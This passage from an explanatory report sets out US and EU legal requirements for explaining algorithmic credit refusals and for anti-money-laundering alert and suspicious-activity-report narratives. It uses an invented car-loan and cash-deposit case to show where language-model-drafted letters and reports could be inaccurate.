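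The comments don't fit a language model that makes the decision itself. Regulation B treats any system that fails its statistical tests for credit scoring as judgmental, so such a model would probably fall under comment 6, which assumes a person reviewed the file. Comment 2 would still apply, so the bank would have to find out which factors the language model had actually used.

### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

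Both example methods in comment 5 compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average become the principal reasons.

Suppose the bank converts its car-loan model into a scorecard on which more points mean less risk. One hundred points correspond to one unit of log-odds, and the 20% limit becomes a pass mark of 269 points. The figures are invented.

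| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 30 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| Debt payments | 60 | 108 | 48 | 120 | 60 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 75 | 25 | 80 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 50 | 30 | none (20 above) | 30 | none (20 above) |
| Total | 190 | 273 | 83 | 350 | 160 |

Her biggest shortfall is on debt payments when compared with applicants who barely passed, but on card balances when compared with the average applicant. The second result matches her SHAP values, which also start from the average.

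The bank's choice of method makes no difference to the letter if it lists all three factors in no particular order, but it matters if the bank names only one reason or tells her which was most important. Regulation B doesn't require a ranking, and researchers still dispute how a lender should compute the principal reasons for a complex model's decision. In 2020, the CFPB acknowledged in *Innovation spotlight* that its examples dated from 1982 and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to modern AI.

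### Key factors in a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if it relied on information from a source other than her or its own files. If it used a credit score in refusing her, it must also give her the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. Unlike Regulation B, FCRA requires these factors to be ranked. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the statute's definition, under which they come "in the order of their importance".

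The key factors that affected an applicant's credit score can differ from the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose another lender looks at a credit score that the woman's short credit history has lowered, but refuses her mainly because of her debt payments. It would have to give her both lists, with the length of her credit history as a key factor and her debt payments as a principal reason. A language model told to write a single account could easily merge the lists and tell her that the lender refused her because of her short credit history.

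An applicant's rights can also depend on how the lender got a record. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. In a generated letter, the source of each record therefore needs to come from the bank's files, because the language model can't infer it from the record's contents.

### The circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB explained twice in the early 2020s how these duties apply to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that uses them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable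 models.

The sample forms in Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons for refusal. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If a lender uses an algorithm and refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender saw her profession as a guide to her future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The CFPB had in mind a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

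Lawyers for lenders objected to the circular. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) argued that it had nothing to do with AI, since it could apply whenever a lender uses unusual data. The article also pointed to the enormous gap between the CFPB's examples and the broad reasons on the agency's own sample form, such as "unable to verify income". The second objection has some merit, because a lender could reasonably assume that the wording on its regulator's form was specific enough. But the comments on the sample forms already told lenders not to write "insufficient credit references" if they considered only references from banks, and the CFPB's examples extended this demand for specificity.

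The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* records. They were among 67 documents it decided not to enforce while it reviewed them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal may not be final. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions.

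Most of what the circulars required is still law, because they mainly restated the regulation and its comments. Regulation B has no exception for complex models. Under the comments on the sample forms, ticking the closest reason still isn't enough if it wasn't a factor the lender used. Lenders no longer have to account for the CFPB's examples about professions and shopping, so a lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific, and a court would have to interpret "specific" without the circular's guidance. NCLC (2025) has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

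The loss of the footnote on post-hoc explanations probably matters less, because comment 2 still requires the stated reasons to be accurate. A lender that can't show that its SHAP values match its model can't show that the reasons it took from them are accurate.

### What changed in July 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. The main change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is that the CFPB no longer reads the Act as allowing claims under the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, for instance by choosing a neutral factor as a proxy for race. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying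 and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB's amendment to Regulation B did not change the notice rule. NCLC criticizes the amendment in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* but lists adverse action notices among the provisions left unchanged.

The change does reduce what some applicants can do with a notice. Suppose a lender tells a man that it refused him partly because many former students of his college default on their loans. Before July, he could have argued under Regulation B that this factor disproportionately harmed Black applicants, without proving that the lender intended to discriminate. Now he would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, or use another law. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that state fair-lending laws and, for home loans,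 the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow such claims.

Two lawsuits challenge the amendment. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, and two other groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the Massachusetts plaintiffs. The duty to notify refused applicants doesn't depend on the outcome of either lawsuit.

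### Enforcement and state law

The clearest enforcement case over automated reasons is the Massachusetts attorney general's case against the student lender Earnest. The attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The payment settled several allegations, including discrimination, all of which Earnest denied.

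The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest's notices did not always give the real reason for a refusal. According to the document, employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational factors such as the default rate at the applicant's college, but some versions of the menu left them out. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out the reason for the refusal without being able to see how the credit model had reached its result.

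None of this involved a language model, and no regulator appears to have brought a case over a notice written by one. But the employee had to infer the reasons for refusal, as the "autonomous explainer" of Geng and colleagues does. Massachusetts regarded this guesswork as a violation, and it would be hard for a lender to defend the same method just because a language model used it.

The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods that ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to be able to validate each reason on every notice. These terms bind only Earnest and are stricter than Regulation B, which doesn't require interpretable models. But they show what one enforcer considers adequate.

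Massachusetts's attorney general enforced the federal notice duty without a special AI law, using the state's general consumer protection statute. Colorado has passed a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will then have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

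All the data on the car-loan applicant would include her ten years in one job, which a list of principal reasons for refusal would omit because it helped her. A narrative about the main factors would not be enough on its own.

The advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC's November framework on bank AI ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework is voluntary, though, and the notice duty applies to national banks whether or not the OCC mentions it.

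### Applying the rule to a generated narrative

Regulation B does not forbid a narrative written by a language model, and a lender may describe a refusal in any words it chooses. Only the statement about discrimination has to be "substantially similar" to the official text, so inserting that statement from a template would be safer than letting a model paraphrase it.

A narrative usually contains much more than the law requires, and each extra sentence adds another claim that can be wrong. The following sentences could all appear in a letter to the car-loan applicant.

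| Sentence in the letter | Does Regulation B require it? | Is it accurate in the invented case? |
|---|---|---|
| "One reason was your credit card balances." | Yes, as a principal reason | Yes |
| "Your balances were too high." | No (comment 3) | Yes |
| "They were the most important reason." | No | Only if the bank compares her with all applicants |
| "High balances suggest that you have little financial cushion." | No | Unknown, because the model doesn't measure this |
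| "With average card balances, you would have passed." | No | Yes, with 280 points |
| "With average debt payments, you would have passed." | No | No, with 250 points |

The last sentence is particularly easy to get wrong, because debt payments are her top reason when the bank compares her with people who just passed, and advising her to reduce them sounds natural. The bank can only find out that reducing them wouldn't be enough by rerunning the credit model, which the pipeline of Van den Bulck and colleagues doesn't do.

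The sentence about a financial cushion carries a different legal risk. Under comment 4, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored. A court might treat the sentence as harmless background, or as an extra reason that the bank never used. The text of Regulation B doesn't settle this, and including the sentence gives the bank no legal advantage. Bad advice isn't a "reason", so it may not violate the notice rule, but it could still be deceptive under consumer protection law, which is how Massachusetts described Earnest's inaccurate notices.

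On this reading, the safest notice is a short list. But in its 2020 post, the CFPB hoped that lenders would try interactive features and tell applicants more about how they make decisions, even beyond what the regulation requires. It also treated describing complicated factors accurately and understandably as an open problem. The CFPB later labelled the post an incomplete description of the law, because lenders may not use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons. The two positions are compatible because lenders may explain more, provided that what they add is true. Neither the post nor the label was about language models.

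There is also a legal argument for narratives. Earnest's drop-down menu allegedly failed because it didn't contain the real reasons, and the CFPB criticised checklists for the same weakness in its circular. A language model isn't limited to a menu, so if a credit model refuses someone because of purchases at a particular kind of shop, the language model can write that exact reason, provided that the bank supplies it. This advantage comes from naming the factor in plain words, which takes one sentence, and doesn't extend to the rationale and advice that usually follow.

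A lender must generally keep application records for 25 months, but it doesn't need a copy of each notice if its computer can regenerate all the pertinent information in time for an examination. That exception works for notices built from a template, but a language model can produce different wording from the same input. A lender that kept only the input might be unable to show an examiner or a court what it had told the applicant, so it should store every letter as sent.

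## What European law requires when an algorithm refuses credit

If the woman had applied for her car loan in the European Union, her rights would come from three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; the revised Consumer Credit Directive; and the AI Act. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs the other two laws to complement it. She would generally have to ask for an explanation, but she could then learn more than a US lender has to tell her. She could often also demand that a person look at her case.

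### The ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

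Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and consequences for the applicant. The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful" or "logic". Companies that calculate credit scores argued that these duties didn't apply to them, because the lender makes the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered that argument in December 2023. It was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but refused to name the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy.

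A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU (2023) held that it was, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with the person. The German court had found that when the score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA's reading could also have left the applicant without an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her.

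Calculating such a score is therefore illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring provides one.

The ruling is less clear about lenders that use an agency's score as one input among many. The agency has probably made the decision if a poor score almost always leads to a refusal, but probably not if applicants with poor scores often get loans anyway.

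Whether Article 22 applies also depends on what the bank's own staff do. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explain that an employee's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the employee has the training and authority to depart from the system's recommendation. On a common reading, though, Article 22 doesn't apply if the employee reviews each case, even if the employee nearly always follows the recommendation.

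### What counts as an explanation

Fourteen months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

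An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. She sued. The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her on each factor
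- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

The CJEU held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the company must give one even if its system is complex. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial CJEU press release, states the duty slightly more broadly, saying that she must also be able to understand how the company used her data.

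Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this test. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The CJEU didn't say that every lender must provide one.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see.

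The customer therefore can't insist on receiving everything she would need to check the explanation herself. But an authority or court can obtain the protected material and could compare a company's simple, invented explanation with the real calculation. The word "actually" brings the test close to faithfulness. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was untrue. The CJEU said that if the real profiling had produced a different result from the one the customer received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

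### The Consumer Credit Directive

The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) was due to apply from November 2026. It covers lending decisions that Article 22 may not cover. Under Article 18(8), reproduced by the legal website LawPlayer, a borrower has rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment isn't fully automated. The directive would still apply if a loan officer looked at the woman's 35% risk estimate, considered her file and refused her.

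She could then demand human intervention from the lender. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, lists three parts of this right: a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing. After the review, the lender may still refuse her.

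The directive also limits the information a lender may use. According to a summary by the European Parliament, assessments should use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks don't count as an external source of such information. An explanation that names the data used would help an applicant notice if a lender had broken these rules.

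Because a directive takes effect through national law, a borrower's exact rights depend on her country. Wendehorst and Dorffner, for example, analyse credit checks under Austria's new consumer credit act, the VKrG 2026. If a country is late in passing its version, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank and has to rely on the GDPR.

### The AI Act and its new dates

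The AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law. A language model that decided on loans would be high-risk under the Act, whereas the US banking agencies left such models outside SR 26-2. A language model that only rewords reasons computed elsewhere probably isn't high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness.

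Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output. A bank that buys a credit model could use this article to demand information from the vendor, but a refused applicant can't.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and of the main elements of the decision. In *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, Stanciu (2025) calls this the only right the Act gives to affected people.

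According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 broader than Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would cover decisions people make based on an AI system's output. They add that the SCHUFA ruling has since removed much of the need for it. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so for consumer loans the GDPR and the directive will often apply instead. Article 86 could matter more to a self-employed person who wants a business loan from a bank where an employee reviews each case, since the directive protects only consumers.

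In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

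However, a refused applicant probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. In the version published by Osborne Clarke, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly after it. "Operators" includes deployers, so a literal reading exempts a bank from Article 86 for every credit model it uses today.

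The wording of the article favours the banks, so an applicant refused credit in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. But a court could still conclude that lawmakers didn't mean to suspend an individual's right to an explanation, because the recital on this grace period, in the official text on EUR-Lex, mainly discusses developers' duties and the certification of products.

Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that when the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the campaign group Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge or consent. The delay leaves the GDPR's rights to information and explanation in place. The warning about bias is stronger, because developers now have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, and an applicant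 can't detect bias from an explanation of her own case.

### How the European and US standards differ

A US lender must give a statement of reasons after almost any refusal, including one made entirely by a person, while the GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions. Where the GDPR right applies, it requires more detail. Regulation B lets the lender name the principal reasons without saying how they counted against the applicant, but the CJEU requires the lender to explain how it used the applicant's data to reach the result. In the invented case, a European explanation would have to mention the woman's ten years in one job, which a US notice could omit.

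US law requires the stated reasons to be specific and accurate, while the European test is whether the applicant can understand what happened. A table of SHAP values in log-odds would probably fail the European test because, like a formula, it would not be intelligible to the applicant. A bare list of factors is easy to read but might fail because it omits the procedure used to reach the decision.

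In the EU, a refused applicant has a right to have a person review the decision under the GDPR if it was fully automated, and under the directive if automation played any part in assessing her. Regulation B gives no such right. The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so in Europe a narrative also has to give her something specific to dispute.

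### What a generated narrative would have to contain

For the invented car loan, a narrative along these lines would probably meet the court's test:

> Our system refused your application automatically. It used four facts about you: your card balances, your debt payments, your missed payments and your time in your current job. It estimated a 35% chance that you would not repay, and we refuse applications when that chance is above 20%. Your time in your current job lowered the estimate, and the other three facts raised it. If your card balances had been 45% of your limit instead of 85%, with everything else the same, we would have approved the loan.

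The bank would also have to tell her, preferably in fixed text, how to get a person to review the decision.

A language model could write most of this from an attribution table, the credit model's output and the bank's 20% limit. For the last sentence, the bank has to rerun the credit model on changed data, which gives the following results.

| Change, with everything else the same | Estimated risk | Decision |
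|---|---|---|
| Card balances at 45% of limit, not 85% | 19.8% | Approved |
| Debt payments at 25% of income, not 45% | 19.8% | Approved |
| No missed payments, not one | 25.0% | Refused |
| 26 years in current job, not 10 | 19.8% | Approved |

All four results are correct, but the last is useless to her. The court's suggestion doesn't say which changes a lender should choose.

A language model that has to infer the reasons for a refusal can't reliably meet the test, because it has no information about which procedure the bank applied. If the language model made the decision itself, a bank that can't establish how it used the applicant's data has little defence, because the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse.

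Even when the language model has the right information, making the text plainer can make it less accurate. "If your card balances had been 45% of your limit, we would have approved the loan" is easier to read than a version that adds "and nothing else had been different". But without those words it sounds like a promise, and the applicant might pay down her cards with a new loan that raises her debt payments. With an XGBoost model, the 45% figure might hold only for someone with her exact record, and a complete account of how card balances affect risk could take pages.

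A large number of inputs creates another conflict. A letter that lists 200 inputs isn't concise, but one that names only the most important doesn't tell the applicant what other data the bank used. The bank could put the inputs into groups, such as "your payment history over the past two years", and attach the full list. This seems compatible with the ruling, because the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of her data. The groups must be accurate, though. If the model used only missed card payments, "payment history" would suggest that it had also used her rent payments.

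A lender must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case. For a generated narrative, that means keeping the score, the attribution table and the counterfactual runs with the letter, so that an authority can compare the narrative with the calculation.

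## What anti-money-laundering supervisors expect of alerts and reports

The woman's cash deposits give the bank a separate duty to explain. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute against money laundering, banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to FinCEN. Because the report concerns her conduct, a language model's draft of it has to match the bank's transaction records, rather than the credit model that a refusal letter has to match.

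### One case from alert to decision

Suppose she deposits $9,400, $9,200, $9,600 and $9,300 in cash on four different days between 3 and 12 March. Each time, she sends nearly all of the money to the same foreign account within a day. A US bank must file a currency report whenever a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in one business day, so none of her deposits requires one.

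Either a fixed rule or a statistical model could raise an alert. A fixed rule, which banks call a scenario, might flag anyone who makes three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 in a month. A statistical model might compare a customer with similar customers and score the account at 0.93, above the bank's review threshold of 0.80.

An investigator then looks at her account history and at what the bank knows about her job and income, and may ask her where the cash came from. Deposits just under $10,000 don't justify a report by themselves, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). If the transactions total at least $5,000, the bank must file when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, she arranged them to avoid the currency report, an offence called structuring. The investigator might close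 the case if she can show that she has been selling her late father's tools and sending the proceeds to her brother, but the bank will probably file if the records contradict her story.

The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it detects them on 16 March, the deadline is 15 April. It could take up to 30 more days if it had no suspect, but here it knows whose account it is. If the deposits continue, the bank can follow FinCEN's suggested timetable and file again within 150 days of the original detection, covering the 90 days after the first report. FinCEN made clear in 2025 that this timetable is optional. The bank also doesn't have to review her account separately after filing, as long as its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch further activity.

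### Two things to explain

People inside and outside the bank may ask why the system raised an alert or what the customer did. The answers to these two questions have to match different records.

| | Why did the system raise or miss the alert? | What did the customer do? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Validators, auditors and examiners | The bank's investigators, then law enforcement |
| What the answer must match | The rule or model | Transaction records and the customer's file |
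| Example of an answer | "She made at least three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 in a month." | "She deposited $37,500 in cash and sent nearly all of it abroad." |
| Example of an error | SHAP gives the credit to the wrong input | The draft contains a wrong date or an invented conversation |

A bank can easily explain why a fixed rule flagged a customer, because anyone can see which conditions she met, but it needs a method such as SHAP to explain an alert from a statistical model. Missed alerts are harder to explain with either system. If the police arrest a customer whom the bank never flagged, the bank may have missed her because a threshold was set too high, a branch's data never reached the system, or a model gave cash deposits too little weight. An explanation of the alerts that did go off doesn't show which of these happened.

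A suspicious activity report explains why the customer's activity is suspicious, so the bank may rely on facts that it found only after the alert. For example, if the model flagged a customer for the speed of her transfers and the investigator then noticed that she had used four different branches, the report can begin with the branches. A US lender can't add later findings to a refusal notice in this way, because the notice must give the reasons the lender actually used.

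A poor explanation of the alert can still damage the report. If SHAP wrongly attributes the alert to the foreign transfers, a busy investigator may examine those and ignore the deposits. The report could then leave out the most important evidence even if every sentence in it is true.

### What the narrative has to contain

The report form has fields for the customer's identity, the dates and type of activity, and the bank's contact details (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025, *Co-Investigator AI*). The narrative explains how these facts fit together. FinCEN's guidance package on narratives recommends an introduction that states the purpose of the report, a body that sets out the facts in order, and a conclusion on what the bank has done or plans to do. Transaction logs and other supporting documents generally stay at the bank, which must keep them for five years, so an investigator may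 at first have only the narrative to work from.

A language model might produce sentences like these for the invented case:

| Sentence in the draft | Record to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "She made four cash deposits totalling $37,500." | Transaction ledger | Correct |
| "Each deposit was below $10,000." | Transaction ledger | Correct |
| "She told a teller that she wanted to avoid paperwork." | Branch notes | Invented |
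| "She appears to have structured the deposits." | The evidence as a whole | A judgment for the investigator |

The third sentence is the most dangerous. Structuring depends on intent, and the ledger can't prove her intent. A remark to a teller would be strong evidence, so inventing one could make an ambiguous case look clear. She would also have little chance to correct it, because she can't know the report exists.

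### Decisions not to file

If the investigator closes the case, FinCEN and the banking agencies neither require nor expect the bank to record why, as they confirmed in the 2025 answers. FinCEN used to encourage banks to do so. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

This reduces paperwork, but it also weakens one argument for generated narratives, since a bank doesn't need a language model to write two sentences. The risk is greater if the model recommends which alerts to close, because no one outside the bank sees a wrongly closed alert, while a false report reaches an investigator who might notice the error. A bank that lets a language model close alerts should keep the evidence and the stated reason for each one so that its own auditors can check a sample, even though FinCEN doesn't ask for these records.

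### The 2021 statement and its withdrawal

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), known as SR 21-8, gave banks specific advice for five years on how model risk guidance applied to monitoring systems. The banking agencies wrote it in response to questions from the industry. The nonbinding statement left each bank to decide whether a particular system was a model and gave examples of systems that probably were not, such as a report that lists every wire transfer above a set value.

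The agencies considered it prudent to test the thresholds of a bank's automated monitoring system periodically, whatever the bank called the system. They also wanted someone independent to validate its method and effectiveness. A bank that bought its system from a vendor was still responsible for complying with the law.

The agencies recognised that monitoring models differ from credit models in two ways. A bank may prefer a model that raises more false alerts if it also misses fewer criminals. The bank may also never learn whether the people it reported committed a crime, which makes outcomes analysis difficult. Google's argument for relying mainly on outcome testing is therefore weaker for money laundering than for card fraud, where victims usually complain.

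SR 26-2, which replaced SR 21-8 in April 2026, has no section on money laundering. It also defines a model more narrowly. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies dropped the word "mathematical" from the description of the theories and techniques that a model applies. They also excluded deterministic rules, so the scenario that flagged the four deposits would normally fall outside the guidance. Many banks' monitoring consists largely of such scenarios.

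The exclusion applies only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the design or use of the rule. The scenario is outside the guidance if someone at the bank chose $8,000 because it seemed reasonable. But if an analyst chose it because 99% of similar customers make smaller deposits, an examiner could argue that statistics underpin the rule. The wording allows that reading, although it would be odd for a carefully chosen threshold to get more scrutiny than a guess.

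SR 26-2 still covers the statistical model that scored her account at 0.93, but not a language model that drafts the report, because it excludes generative AI. The bank must still test its scenarios, since the Bank Secrecy Act separately requires an independent audit of its whole anti-money-laundering programme.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

In a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) wrote that it shares concerns that model risk guidance may be too burdensome and "ill-fitted" to illicit finance. It plans to discuss the matter with the banking agencies.

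FinCEN's 7 April proposal would rewrite the requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes and replace a 2024 proposal, which FinCEN is withdrawing. Three of the banking regulators proposed matching rules at the same time. The Federal Reserve followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late October, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it in final form, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, so December 2027 is the earliest possible date.

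The proposal separates the design of a programme ("establishment") from its operation ("maintenance"). FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that once a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank's failure to carry it out was significant or systemic. A banking regulator planning a significant supervisory action would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice and a chance to comment.

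FinCEN also encourages banks to consider new technology, including generative AI, although it wouldn't require any particular tool. A bank that experiments responsibly would face no extra risk of enforcement "solely" because it used innovative technology. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses tools such as AI that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. For a drafting tool to count in the bank's favour, the bank would therefore need evidence that the tool helped, and the most relevant evidence would be more useful reports.

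*Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker. For generated narratives, the answer may depend on what counts as a systemic failure under the proposed rule. Human investigators make different mistakes in different reports, but a single language model that drafts every report can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, which could turn an isolated error into a systemic one.

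### New York's Part 504 and the Wolfsberg principles

New York requires more documentation than FinCEN does. Since 2017, Part 504 of the state's financial services regulations has applied to banks chartered by New York, branches of foreign banks licensed by the state, and some other firms. These firms must document their detection scenarios and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them. They must test the whole monitoring programme before and after launch, including its data and the logic of its scenarios. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance each year.

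Part 504 applies to monitoring scenarios whether or not they count as models, so a New York bank must test them even if they fall outside the narrower definition in SR 26-2. It also requires written protocols on how staff investigate alerts, who decides whether to file a report, and how the bank documents that process. A New York bank therefore can't treat FinCEN's answer on closed cases as permission to keep no record of how it decides. If a language model recommended closing an alert, the bank would have to include that step in its protocol and name the people responsible.

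The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published voluntary principles for AI in financial crime compliance in 2022. The principles are legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and oversight, and openness and transparency. Almost any well-run system could meet them, so they are more useful as a checklist for managers than as a test of whether a particular report is accurate.

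### Data-driven monitoring in Europe

The online bank bunq and its supervisor, the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank, DNB), went to court over how far data analysis can replace questions to customers. DNB objected that bunq did not find out enough from new customers about why they wanted an account. bunq argued that it could work out the purpose from data and then watch for transactions that didn't fit.

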